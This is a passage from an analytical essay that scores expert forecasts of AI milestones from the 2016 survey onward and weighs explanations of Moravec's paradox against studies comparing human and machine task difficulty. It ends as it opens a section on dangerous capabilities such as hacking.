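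Laundry, by contrast, has taken longer than predicted. Researchers gave it even odds of being automated by the end of 2021, but five years later Figure's robots still failed more than a third of the time when folding towels in unfamiliar homes. A shop employee can also fold shirts, and does so quickly. LEGO is less certain because fewer companies have a reason to try it, but no robot is known to assemble whatever set it is given.

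### Different wording, different forecasts

The years in the table come only from the researchers who estimated how long it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The rest estimated the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. These are two ways of asking for the same information, but the answers often didn't match.

For the essay, the first group's median forecast was a 50% chance within seven years, while the second group, whose question was worded differently, gave a median of only a 25% chance within ten. The first group's forecast later became the survey's most admired success because it pointed to 2023, seven years after 2016. The second group's forecast was much too late. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups' answers, which gave 9.6 years for the essay and 43.4 for theorems.

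The samples for individual tasks were also small. Thirty-one people gave forecasts about theorems, split between the two wordings, so the 50-year median comes from perhaps 15 people.

Another change of wording moved the forecasts for human-level AI by decades. As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. When the question was about every occupation, the time to a 50% chance was 122 years. The gap makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can do every job.

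The survey also asked about four particular jobs, including truck driver and AI researcher. The forecasts varied with where people had been undergraduates:

| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck driver | 13.2 years | 10.6 years | 10.2 years |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 years | 20.2 years | 10.0 years |
| Surgeon | 46.4 years | 41.0 years | 31.4 years |
| AI researcher | 80.0 years | 123.6 years | 109.0 years |

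Automating AI research is the only dangerous capability among the survey's tasks and jobs. The researchers placed it last of the four jobs, about 65 to 115 years after truck driving. They also predicted that their own job would be automated only after machines could do everything.

AI Impacts warns against comparing these figures with the milestones, since a job includes many tasks and people may answer differently when they picture a whole occupation. The warning is fair, but the order within the table is still informative. The forecasts at both ends of the table remain unsettled. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight in Texas without a human driver in 2025, but only on selected routes, and nobody has shown that machines can do the whole job better and more cheaply than human drivers. AI hasn't replaced AI researchers either, though it does a growing share of their work.

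### Comparing the two orders

A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it for the six milestones, we rank them by forecast and again by outcome. Tied milestones get the average of their ranks, so laundry and LEGO, both unfinished, each get 5.5 for outcome. We then subtract the average rank, 3.5, from every rank and multiply the two results for each milestone.

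| Milestone | Forecast rank | Actual rank | Forecast rank minus 3.5 | Actual rank minus 3.5 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laundry | 1 | 5.5 | −2.5 | 2 | −5 |
| Essay | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 3.75 |
| Race | 3.5 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| LEGO | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Putnam | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.25 |
| Theorems | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The products add up to −2.25. Dividing this by 17, the sum of the squares in each "minus 3.5" column, gives −0.13. On these six tasks, the researchers' order was no better than a random one.

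But the result depends heavily on which tasks are included. Poker, for example, had a median forecast of three years, and a program called Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019.

| Tasks included | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Five, without the essay | −0.55 |
| All six | −0.13 |
| All six, with theorems counted as not done | 0.09 |
| Seven, with poker added | 0.30 |
| Four, without laundry and LEGO | 0.80 |

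A writer could make the researchers look good or bad by citing only the last row or only the first. The same selection effect applies to the six tasks, because they make a striking contrast between robots and mathematics. With so few tasks, chance often produces correlations of this size. For six tasks, the correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The researchers had the essay, the race and the two kinds of mathematics in roughly the right order, although they predicted the mathematics decades too late. Their main error, shown in the last row, was expecting manual dexterity to come early. Moravec's paradox is a warning against this mistake, and as professionals they had very likely heard of it.

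### Levermore's score

A fairer test uses all 32 milestones. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Patrick Levermore (2023) checked which ones labs had publicly reached by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, so he compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years. He judged that AI had reached 10 milestones, compared with the roughly nine that the researchers had expected.

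He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A task that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, so a 10% forecast for something that happens costs (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. Levermore used only the three probabilities in the survey and generally rounded down. If a task had a 10% chance by year three and 50% by year ten, he scored it as 10%. His rulings produce these figures:

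| Forecast | Milestones | Happened | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |

The total penalty is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a score of 0.21. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

Levermore tested the dates by lengthening and shortening every forecast timeline. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to take two-thirds as long. So their general sense of the pace over those years was about right.

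To test the order, he shuffled the forecasts once, so that each milestone received the forecast for a different one. This kept the same mix of optimism and caution and changed only which forecast went with which task. The shuffled version scored 0.31, worse than the original. If the researchers had known nothing about which tasks were easier for machines, shuffling should have made no difference on average, so the worse score is evidence that their order carried some information.

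This shuffle was somewhat unlucky. Under Levermore's rulings, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the researchers did, so the evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. The researchers' median dates can also be compared in pairs, each with one milestone that AI had reached and one that it hadn't. The milestone AI had reached was given the earlier date in 61% of these pairs, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%.

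A forecaster with no opinion about the order could also have matched the researchers' score by giving all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, or nine in 32, which scores 0.22. The researchers did better than a typical shuffle, but only by enough to make up for the risk they took in being more confident about some tasks than others. Levermore worried that rounding down treated them unfairly, but reading the chances off straight lines between the survey's three points also gives 0.22.

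A single judgment about whether a milestone was met can also change the score. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then revised two of these judgments after comments on his Effective Altruism Forum post. One was about StarCraft, where DeepMind's program had beaten 99.8% of players but not the very best. That revision didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. The other was about whether AI could explain a program's moves in a game, and revising it raised the score to 0.21.

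Several commenters also thought he was wrong to say that AI couldn't yet write a good school essay. He had found no clear example of an AI essay getting high marks, and a history teacher gave one of ChatGPT's essays 5 out of 9. Counting the essay as done would have worsened the researchers' score to 0.24, even though their median date for it was almost perfect, because their forecast probability at five and a half years was between 10% and 50% and was recorded as 10%.

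### What a longer window shows

The biggest problem with the score is that it covers a short window. By February 2023, no AI had matched the best Putnam entrants or routinely proved publishable theorems. The researchers had expected neither so soon, so both forecasts scored almost perfectly, but within four years both turned out to be wrong by decades.

The other half of the survey allows a later check, because its ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. The median researcher had given these chances:

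- Laundry: 55%
- LEGO: 57.5%
- Race: 30%
- Essay: 25%
- Putnam: 5%
- Theorems: 5%

AI has done the four tasks that researchers rated less likely, if theorems count, and apparently neither of the two they rated more likely. The Brier score for these six forecasts is 0.58, more than twice as bad as the 0.25 from guessing 50% every time. These six were selected, and scoring all 32 would surely give a better result, but it would still include these mistakes.

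A milestone can remain unmet for reasons other than difficulty. In 2016 the researchers were 90% confident that AI would be able to beat the best human players of Angry Birds within six years. AI still couldn't by 2023, and Levermore thought the main reason was that no lab had seriously tried. That explanation doesn't apply to laundry, which several well-funded companies have been trying to automate.

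### Later surveys

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a similar group in late 2019 and received 296 usable responses. The expected date had moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones they repeated, including by 29.3 years for the Putnam milestone and 11.9 years for the theorem milestone. This was a large correction in the right direction, especially since the new question was stricter. Respondents now had to predict when a lab would achieve the task and make it public, rather than only when a lab could achieve it.

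Even so, progress could surprise researchers within months. The 2019 group gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at Atari games by 2024, and in March 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, a program that did so. Zhang and colleagues count this milestone as met but Levermore doesn't, so the result again depends on who is judging.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the original wording. The results puzzled Scott Alexander, who compared the two surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). By his count, the 2016 group had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and he called their accuracy "mind-boggling". The 2022 group had predicted too late a date for all nine milestones that AI had reached by the time he wrote. It had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

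Some of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. They expected AI to win at poker in 2027, but it had already won in 2019. This may have been a trick question, since people don't expect a survey to ask when a past event will happen. But the researchers did no better on five milestones that they expected to take four to ten years, which ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey.

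Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the date. They would give a hard but achievable task about six years whether asked in 2016 or 2022. If AI then does it in 2023, the 2016 group looks much more accurate, though both groups reasoned the same way. The figures partly support him. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date became three years later. If he is right, the 2016 group's accuracy owed a lot to luck.

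He also found that the correlation between the 2022 group's expected order and the real one was only 0.1 to 0.2. For the six milestones above, the correlation is a little higher, at 0.34. The group expected the essay in 2025, laundry, LEGO and the Putnam in 2027, the race in 2032 and theorems in 2037. By 2022, the researchers no longer thought the Putnam was harder than laundry, but they still didn't expect it to come before laundry.

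In late 2023 Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers, by far the largest group yet. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. They gave an even chance of every occupation being automated by 2116, 48 years earlier than in 2022. The strange gap between tasks and jobs had shrunk by about a third, to 69 years.

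### The mathematical olympiad

Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students, offer a test of whether people with a proven forecasting record predict AI progress better than AI researchers do. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have unusually good records on questions about world events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

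Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems. Both groups of forecasters were badly wrong, though knowledge of AI helped more than general forecasting skill. AI specialists had also disagreed in a public exchange that ended in a bet in early 2022. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

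This was one event, and events given a 2.3% chance should sometimes happen. But it wasn't the only such surprise. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. AI solved the Riemann hypothesis more than a month before that deadline.

Forecasts of software skills have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. Respondents predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result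 of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews the writer's January predictions, which compare mathematics with everyday tasks directly. The writer gave AI an 80% chance of organising a child's birthday party by the end of the year, from the invitations to the piñata, and a 20% chance of producing a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science venue. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and the writer thought the paper prediction had been beaten "in spirit", although AI might still have struggled to explain the work in writing. It was still unclear whether AI could organise the party, because nobody had documented one.

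Planned Obsolescence points out that such results arise partly because forecasters choose milestones that are easy to specify, and these are disproportionately easy for AI. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, for example, but organizing a party involves vague goals and unreliable guests, with no set of correct answers to check against.

### Gary Marcus's list

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, avoided relying on any single task. In May 2022 he responded to Elon Musk's remark that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and listed five things that he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029:

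- Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and their motives
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or from conversations with a non-expert
- Turn any proof in the mathematical literature from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

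Marcus would lose if AI could do at least three of the tasks on his list. He did not have to say which would come first, so he avoided the mistake in the 2016 survey. The list also has a date and fairly clear tasks, which makes it easier to score than most predictions by sceptics or enthusiasts.

More than two years before the deadline, AI is furthest along on the last two items, which few people can do. One commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* thought Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, could probably pass the coding test. "Bug-free" and "reliably" are strict conditions, so Marcus could reasonably ask for more evidence.

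Williams writes that the Lean version of the Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines, probably more than people have ever written in the language. Because the proof was new, it doesn't show that AI can translate any existing proof into Lean, but it makes that look like a much smaller step than it did in 2022. Models can also discuss whole novels and films in detail, though people disagree about how reliably they do it.

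The cook is the exception, since no robot seems to have passed even Wozniak's coffee test, which is a small part of that job. Marcus could still win his bet if AI also falls short on two of the other four tasks, but he could lose it even if AI still can't cook.

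## Is there a rule for which tasks machines learn first?

A few striking cases aren't enough to show that machines learn tasks in reverse order of human difficulty, starting with what people find hardest and ending with housework. Many people read Moravec's paradox as this rule, and a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could reliably load a dishwasher. Anyone who wants to forecast with the rule needs a reason to expect it to hold for tasks machines can't do yet, and evidence from tasks that weren't chosen to illustrate it.

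### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec himself explained the pattern by evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die. People inherit the resulting abilities and use them without noticing. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes his description of abstract thought in *Mind Children* as "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". On this view, mathematics seems especially hard only because people are bad at it.

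In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) make the same point about chess. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the best player in history, but writing a program that plays far better isn't particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought Moravec's explanation was incomplete. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, offered a longer version, which he called speculative:

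1. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. At one byte each, storing their strengths would take 100 terabytes.
2. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. (Erdil says 400, which looks too low, but the argument works with either figure.) The synapses would need more than 100,000 times as much space.
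3. So evolution can't have written the strength of each connection into the genes. They have room only for a general design, which includes the brain's layout, the way it learns and some basic instincts. People acquire the rest during their lives.
4. The brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30. That makes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations of learning. Leading AI systems use at least as much computing as this and far more data. Where people are still better, their advantage must therefore come from better learning algorithms.
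5. Evolution will have produced its best algorithms for skills that are both old and valuable for survival or reproduction. Seeing and moving are both. Communication is old, but being good at it doesn't help an animal much when the others are bad at it. Mathematics is too new.
6. After all that optimisation, nearly everyone is about equally good at the old skills. People judge how hard a task is partly by how far ahead the best performers are, so they call these skills easy.

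Erdil concludes that forecasters can measure the gap in performance between a typical person and the best people with the same training, and that the bigger the gap, the sooner machines should master the task. One mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another, he writes, while nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as average. He also expects machines to do better at tasks for which they can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

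The genome arithmetic is convincing, and Moravec (1998) used a version of it himself in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He noted that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons, while a human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons. But this shows only that people must learn most of what they know, not how good their learning algorithms are or whether those algorithms kept improving for as long as evolution worked on them. Erdil concedes that if evolution found the best design early, the extra time would have added nothing.

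I'm not aware of anyone who has tested the gap as a predictor, and it is awkward to use. Everyone practises walking and few people practise chess, so it is hard to compare people with equal training. The gap can also contradict the theory behind it. Violinists who have practised for the same number of years differ enormously in skill, which suggests that machines should learn the violin early, but playing it takes the kind of fine movement that Erdil expects them to learn late.

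### What people write down

Physical Intelligence accepts the evolutionary explanation but treats the paradox mainly as a problem of sparse data. Language models learn from text, and people write down their reasoning much more than their movements. Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words.

Both explanations could be true, but they imply different timelines. If inferior algorithms are holding robots back, somebody has to invent better ones or compensate with an enormous amount of data, whereas if robots mainly lack recordings, a company can pay people to make some. The work on Holson's chores favours the data explanation, since a network without earlier robot training never completed any of them. Erdil could reply that he would expect this, because he thinks more data can compensate for worse algorithms.

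Vision is a better test. It is ancient and valuable, and nearly everyone is good at it, so by the evolutionary account machines should have learned it late. But they could name the objects in photographs by about 2015, wrote good school essays in 2023 and produced major mathematical proofs in 2026, so they learned the oldest of these three skills first. The data explanation easily fits this order, because the web was full of photographs.

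Animals had legs long before they had nimble hands, yet a humanoid robot has beaten the human sprint record while robots still struggle to fold towels. Engineers can simulate legs on a flat track much better than they can simulate cloth, so a robot can practise running in software.

The data explanation is much easier to apply once the outcome is known than before. LeCun's example of the object on the table showed how wrong an expert can be about what a model will learn from text. A forecaster who asks whether there is enough data for a task may be guessing almost as much as one who asks whether the task is hard.

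### Four boxes of tasks

Narayanan thinks there may be nothing to explain. He argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find interesting. Suppose someone lists 100 tasks and finds 25 of each possible kind:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for people | 25, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is | 25, such as playing soccer |
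| Hard for people | 25, such as searching the web | 25, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts |

The examples are Narayanan's, but the numbers are invented to illustrate the effect. The numerator of the correlation is the product of the two boxes where people and machines agree, minus the product of the two where they disagree. The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Here the numerator is 25 × 25 minus 25 × 25, which is zero, so human difficulty does not predict machine difficulty.

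Nobody discusses two of the boxes, because programmers solve tasks like tic-tac-toe every day without remarking on it and serious researchers mostly avoid problems that look hopeless. Removing those boxes leaves only soccer and web search. The top of the fraction becomes 0 × 0 minus 25 × 25, or −625. Each row and column now has 25 tasks, so the bottom is 625 and the correlation is −1. The paradox now holds perfectly for the remaining tasks, although no task got any easier or harder.

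If people neglect the dull boxes but still talk about five tasks from each, the correlation remains strong, at (25 − 625) / 900, or −0.67.

This doesn't prove the true correlation is zero. Nobody knows how many tasks belong in each box, and there may be no right answer, since anyone can make up more tasks. The sorting is also debatable. Soccer is easy to play badly, and searching millions of pages by hand is more slow than difficult. But people who cite the paradox as a rule have to show that it holds outside the two interesting boxes, and Narayanan is right that they haven't.

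His hopeless box also causes a practical problem for the reversed ranking. A forecaster in 2026 is choosing among tasks that machines can't do yet. Under that ranking, machines should learn the tasks hardest for people first, which would put predicting the stock market well ahead of soccer. It would also favour the thousands of NP-complete problems, for which computer scientists have strong reasons to think no program can find exact answers efficiently in every case. I can't see any reason to expect machines to learn tasks in that order.

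### Closed and open problems

Narayanan thinks it matters more whether a problem is closed or open. A closed problem, such as chess, has fixed rules and a clear result. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning included STRIPS, a program from the 1970s that could plan how to stack blocks. Programs like it went wrong in real situations, which depend on common sense and facts nobody had listed.

He suggests that the obstacle may be a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to check an answer quickly and accurately. A chess program can play millions of games and immediately check which moves won, but nobody can tell a program which of its million legal arguments were good. In medicine, he adds, AI may be limited by current human knowledge. From this he draws the much bolder conclusion that "superhuman AI reasoning is a myth", and he says much of his writing is based on it.

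That claim proved wrong in 2026 for at least one field, mathematics. Williams reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, after mathematicians had failed to do so for 167 years. Narayanan had also named scientific research as a kind of open-ended reasoning that AI was nowhere near taking over.

He could answer that mathematics is closed because a computer can check a proof. That is true, and it supports his idea about verifiers. But mathematics is open in another respect. A chess player chooses from a few dozen legal moves, while a mathematician may need a definition that nobody has thought of. AI managed this anyway, so he now has to limit his claim about reasoning to fields such as law, where checking is slow or people disagree about the answer.

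*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) includes checking in a simple model of how much human work remains when AI does a task. Let E be the size of the task and ν the share of it that is new. Let v be how easily a computer can check the result, from 0 to 1, and α how well the AI corrects itself. The human effort is then roughly ν(1 − αv)E. If a fifth of the task is new, checking is perfect and α is one half, the effort falls from 20% of E to 10%. It doesn't fall to zero, because a person still has to decide what the result should be. The model is assumed rather than measured, but it separates how new a task is from how hard its result is to check, which the word "hard" usually mixes together.

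Easy checking isn't enough on its own either. Anyone can see whether a towel is folded, but a robot needs a minute or more for each attempt, and somebody may then have to crumple the towel again. A computer, by contrast, can test proofs day and night.

### Comparing difficulty item by item

Researchers have recently begun to do what Narayanan said nobody had done, although for small sets of tasks. The most revealing result comes from Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. They gave 100 puzzles to people recruited online and to one model each from Google (Gemini 3.5 Flash), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol). There were 20 puzzles of each of five types:

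- Combine four numbers to make 24
- Find the shortest path through a maze
- Place rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another
- Find a square in Minesweeper that must be safe or must be a mine
- Make one legal move in Sudoku

People and models could solve nearly all of the tasks, so the researchers compared effort instead of success. They measured people's effort by the median time to a correct answer, and models' effort by the median amount of text produced while reasoning.

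Within each type, the puzzles that took people longer also took the models longer, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32.

Both results can be true because people and models find different types hard. A harder maze is harder for both people and models. But number puzzles were the hardest type for people and the easiest for all three models. Mazes were the hardest type for the models and easier than average for people. In the pooled figures, these differences between types outweigh the agreement within each type.

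Human difficulty may therefore be a decent guide to which of two mazes will be harder for a model, but a bad guide to whether mazes will be harder for it than sums. The reassurance people take from everyday tasks always relies on comparing different types of task. The negative pooled correlation doesn't confirm Moravec's claim, though, because Narayanan's selection problem applies here too. With only five types, replacing the number puzzles and the mazes could probably make the correlation positive.

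Other studies cover a wider range of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, compared how long people took on programming and similar tasks with how often models succeeded at them. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used the New York Times Spelling Bee, with data from 10,000 human solvers for each puzzle. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) tested judgments about physical events in videos. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), by Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, compared the results of thousands of language models on six collections of questions with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade.

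| Tasks | Measure of human difficulty | Correlation with machine difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software tasks | Time taken, on a logarithmic scale | About 0.9 |
| Puzzles of one type | Time taken | 0.59 to 0.72 |
| Spelling Bee | Results of human solvers | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Physical events in videos | Results of human viewers | 0.38 |
| Test questions | Grade level, length, expert ratings | Mostly near zero, 0.56 at most |
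| Puzzles of five types | Time taken | −0.51 to −0.32 |

Only the last row supports a reversed ranking. In the other rows, machines mostly have more trouble with tasks that people find hard, though the difference ranges from small to large. METR found that the time people need for a task accounts for about 80% of the variation in success, and the software figure is the square root of that share.

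The low figures need some care because Kordi and colleagues compared the models with labels that people had attached to questions, and these labels may be poor measures of what people can do. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used better data, from students who had tried questions for medical licensing, English reading and college admission tests. They found that questions many students got wrong were often trivial for models. But when a model gets nearly everything right, its few mistakes provide little evidence about which questions are hard.

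The video results can mislead in a similar way. On the clips that fewer than half of people judged correctly, people scored 30.7% and a model called V-JEPA2 scored 50.4%. The questions have two possible answers, so the model did about as well as random guessing. People scored below chance because this set includes only clips that fooled most of them.

Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, fall somewhere in between. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents had to use ordinary programs through the screen. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 44.4% of the easy ones. But only 11.1% of the tasks that people found easy were easy for agents too, because seeing the screen and clicking on the right thing still caused trouble. (The percentages for the easy tasks are all ninths, so there may have been very few of them.)

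For tasks done by typing commands, *TerminalWorld* (2026) found that the number of commands in the human solution predicts agents' success better than the time a person takes. Agents succeeded on at most 41.2% of tasks that needed more than 20 commands, even if a person could finish them quickly, and on up to 70.6% of tasks that needed six to ten. According to *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), people who write such tests often find, after trying a task on several models, that one they thought was hard is easy, or the reverse.

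*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also warns against relying only on how long a task takes people. Models fail at some spatial and physical puzzles that people solve quickly, and quickly finish some work that would take a person an extremely long time. METR's strong correlation comes mostly from software tasks, so it is closer to Wang's result for one type of puzzle than to a law about all tasks.

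### An index built on the paradox

The economist Jacob Schaal has tried to apply Erdil's theory to the whole American job market. For Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, three language models rated some 19,000 work tasks from a US government database. They gave each task 0, 1 or 2 points on four questions:

- Do trained workers differ a lot in how well they do it?
- Are there many digital examples of it?
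- Can someone do it without much tacit knowledge?
- Can someone do it without the physical and social skills at which the brain is especially efficient?

A task's score is the average of the four, and a job's score is the average of its task scores, with central tasks counting double. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers scored near the top. Riggers, power-line installers and quarry workers who split rock scored at the bottom.

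Schaal reports a correlation of 0.72 with a well-known earlier index. That index also used a language model's ratings, so the agreement shows that such ratings are fairly consistent, but testing whether they are right would require comparing them with the jobs that machines go on to do.

The index can't test the paradox either, because its scoring assumes the paradox is true. Under the instructions, the models had to give physical work, such as plumbing repairs, a low score on the last question, so manual jobs predictably ended up at the bottom. Scores on the tacit knowledge question also tended to conflict with scores on the other three. Senior managers, for example, have a lot of tacit knowledge but also vary a lot in performance. So the explanations grouped under Moravec's name don't always lead to the same predictions.

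A newer index, from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), rates how well AI could learn tasks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. It gives a zero to any task that fails a test of physical feasibility, and 43.9% of nearly 18,000 tasks fail. These zeros may be a reasonable summary of the present, but as a forecast they rule out the kind of progress that robots made on Holson's chores. They also can't distinguish a task that robots will learn next year from one they will learn in 2060.

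### How forecasts from the reversed ranking did

Three writers have used the reversed ranking to make predictions about particular skills or jobs.

| Forecast | Sooner | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steven Pinker, 1994 | Stock analysts, petrochemical engineers, parole board members | Gardeners, receptionists, cooks |
| Moravec, 1998 | Chess, proving theorems | Locomotion, hand-eye coordination, social interaction |
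| Erdil, 2024 | Abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, parts of senior management | Car mechanics, plumbers, surgeons |

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He said that workers who deal with the hard problems were in danger of being replaced by machines, while those who deal with the easy ones were "secure in their jobs for decades to come".

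After 32 years, Pinker is right about cooks and mostly right about gardeners, although robots now mow many lawns. Receptionists still exist, but phone menus and booking websites have taken over much of their work. Engineers changed the task so that these systems could do it without recognising a face or walking across a room, two of the abilities that he thought made such jobs safe.

The other half of his forecast has done worse. Companies still employ stock analysts and petrochemical engineers, and people still sit on parole boards, though software does part of the analysis. Pinker gave no date for their replacement, so he could still be right. But someone who had divided the six jobs at random would have a similar record so far, because most jobs from 1994 still exist.

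Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape and computers as water slowly rising over it. Arithmetic and memorising were lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were foothills that the water had just reached, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the high peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks "within another half century", so by about 2048.

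Moravec based his dates on computing power. He estimated that matching the retina took about a billion instructions a second and that the brain was 100,000 times as large, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He thought home computers would reach this before 2030. The best graphics cards for video games passed roughly that many arithmetic operations a second in 2025, so this part of the forecast was accurate. He had been much too hopeful earlier. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could get there in about ten years.

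The economist Robin Hanson doubted that abilities would follow computing power so closely. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that Moravec's evidence came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which researchers already considered limited by computing power. Other fields might be limited by how much knowledge a program contained. Moravec replied that human intuition needs both fast computing and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". His reply was good and anticipated the data explanation, but it also meant that he couldn't predict from computing speed alone when machines would master a given task.

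The order of Moravec's landscape is harder to score. Chess doesn't count as a prediction, because Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov the year before. Theorem proving had barely begun. A program had settled one difficult conjecture in algebra in 1996, but AI didn't prove major theorems regularly until 2026. By then chatbots had been holding fluent conversations for more than three years, so machines had acquired a good part of a skill he placed on a peak before they mastered one he placed in the foothills. Robots began to outrun people at about the same time as AI began to prove major theorems regularly. Only hand-eye coordination clearly came later, as Moravec expected. If the 1996 proof counts as mastery of theorem proving, his order would be entirely correct.

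Erdil's forecast has the best record of the three, but it is only two years old. He was right about mathematics, which AI researchers surveyed in 2022 had expected to take until the late 2030s. He has been largely right about software, where AI can do many tasks that take a person hours. No robot has replaced plumbers, car mechanics or surgeons. His prediction about management is too vague to score yet, since he expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them.

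Some of this was easy to foresee in December 2024, when models could already write useful code and make attractive pictures. More importantly, Erdil's success doesn't show that evolution or the gap between performers is the reason, because almost any of the explanations would have led to the same list. Code and mathematics are recent skills at which people vary a lot, but they also have plenty of written examples and results that a computer can check. Plumbing has none of these features, except perhaps the last.

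These explanations differ more about what should happen to plumbers next. If the main obstacle is missing data, robots should improve steadily as companies pay for more recordings, at a pace that depends largely on how much they spend. If evolution gave people much better algorithms for using their hands, robots may keep needing huge numbers of examples for each new kind of pipe until somebody invents a better way for them to learn.

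## Did cyber, research and persuasion abilities wait for everyday skills?

Hacking, persuasion and AI research don't require a body, so whatever keeps robots from fixing pipes needn't delay these abilities. But if AI had to learn everyday skills before dangerous ones, all three should have come late. There are now enough measurements to compare when AI gained each ability with what it still couldn't do at the time.

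The comparison depends on what "as good as a skilled person" means. A program may beat professionals at a set exercise long before it can do their job, so each ability below has more than one date.

### Hacking

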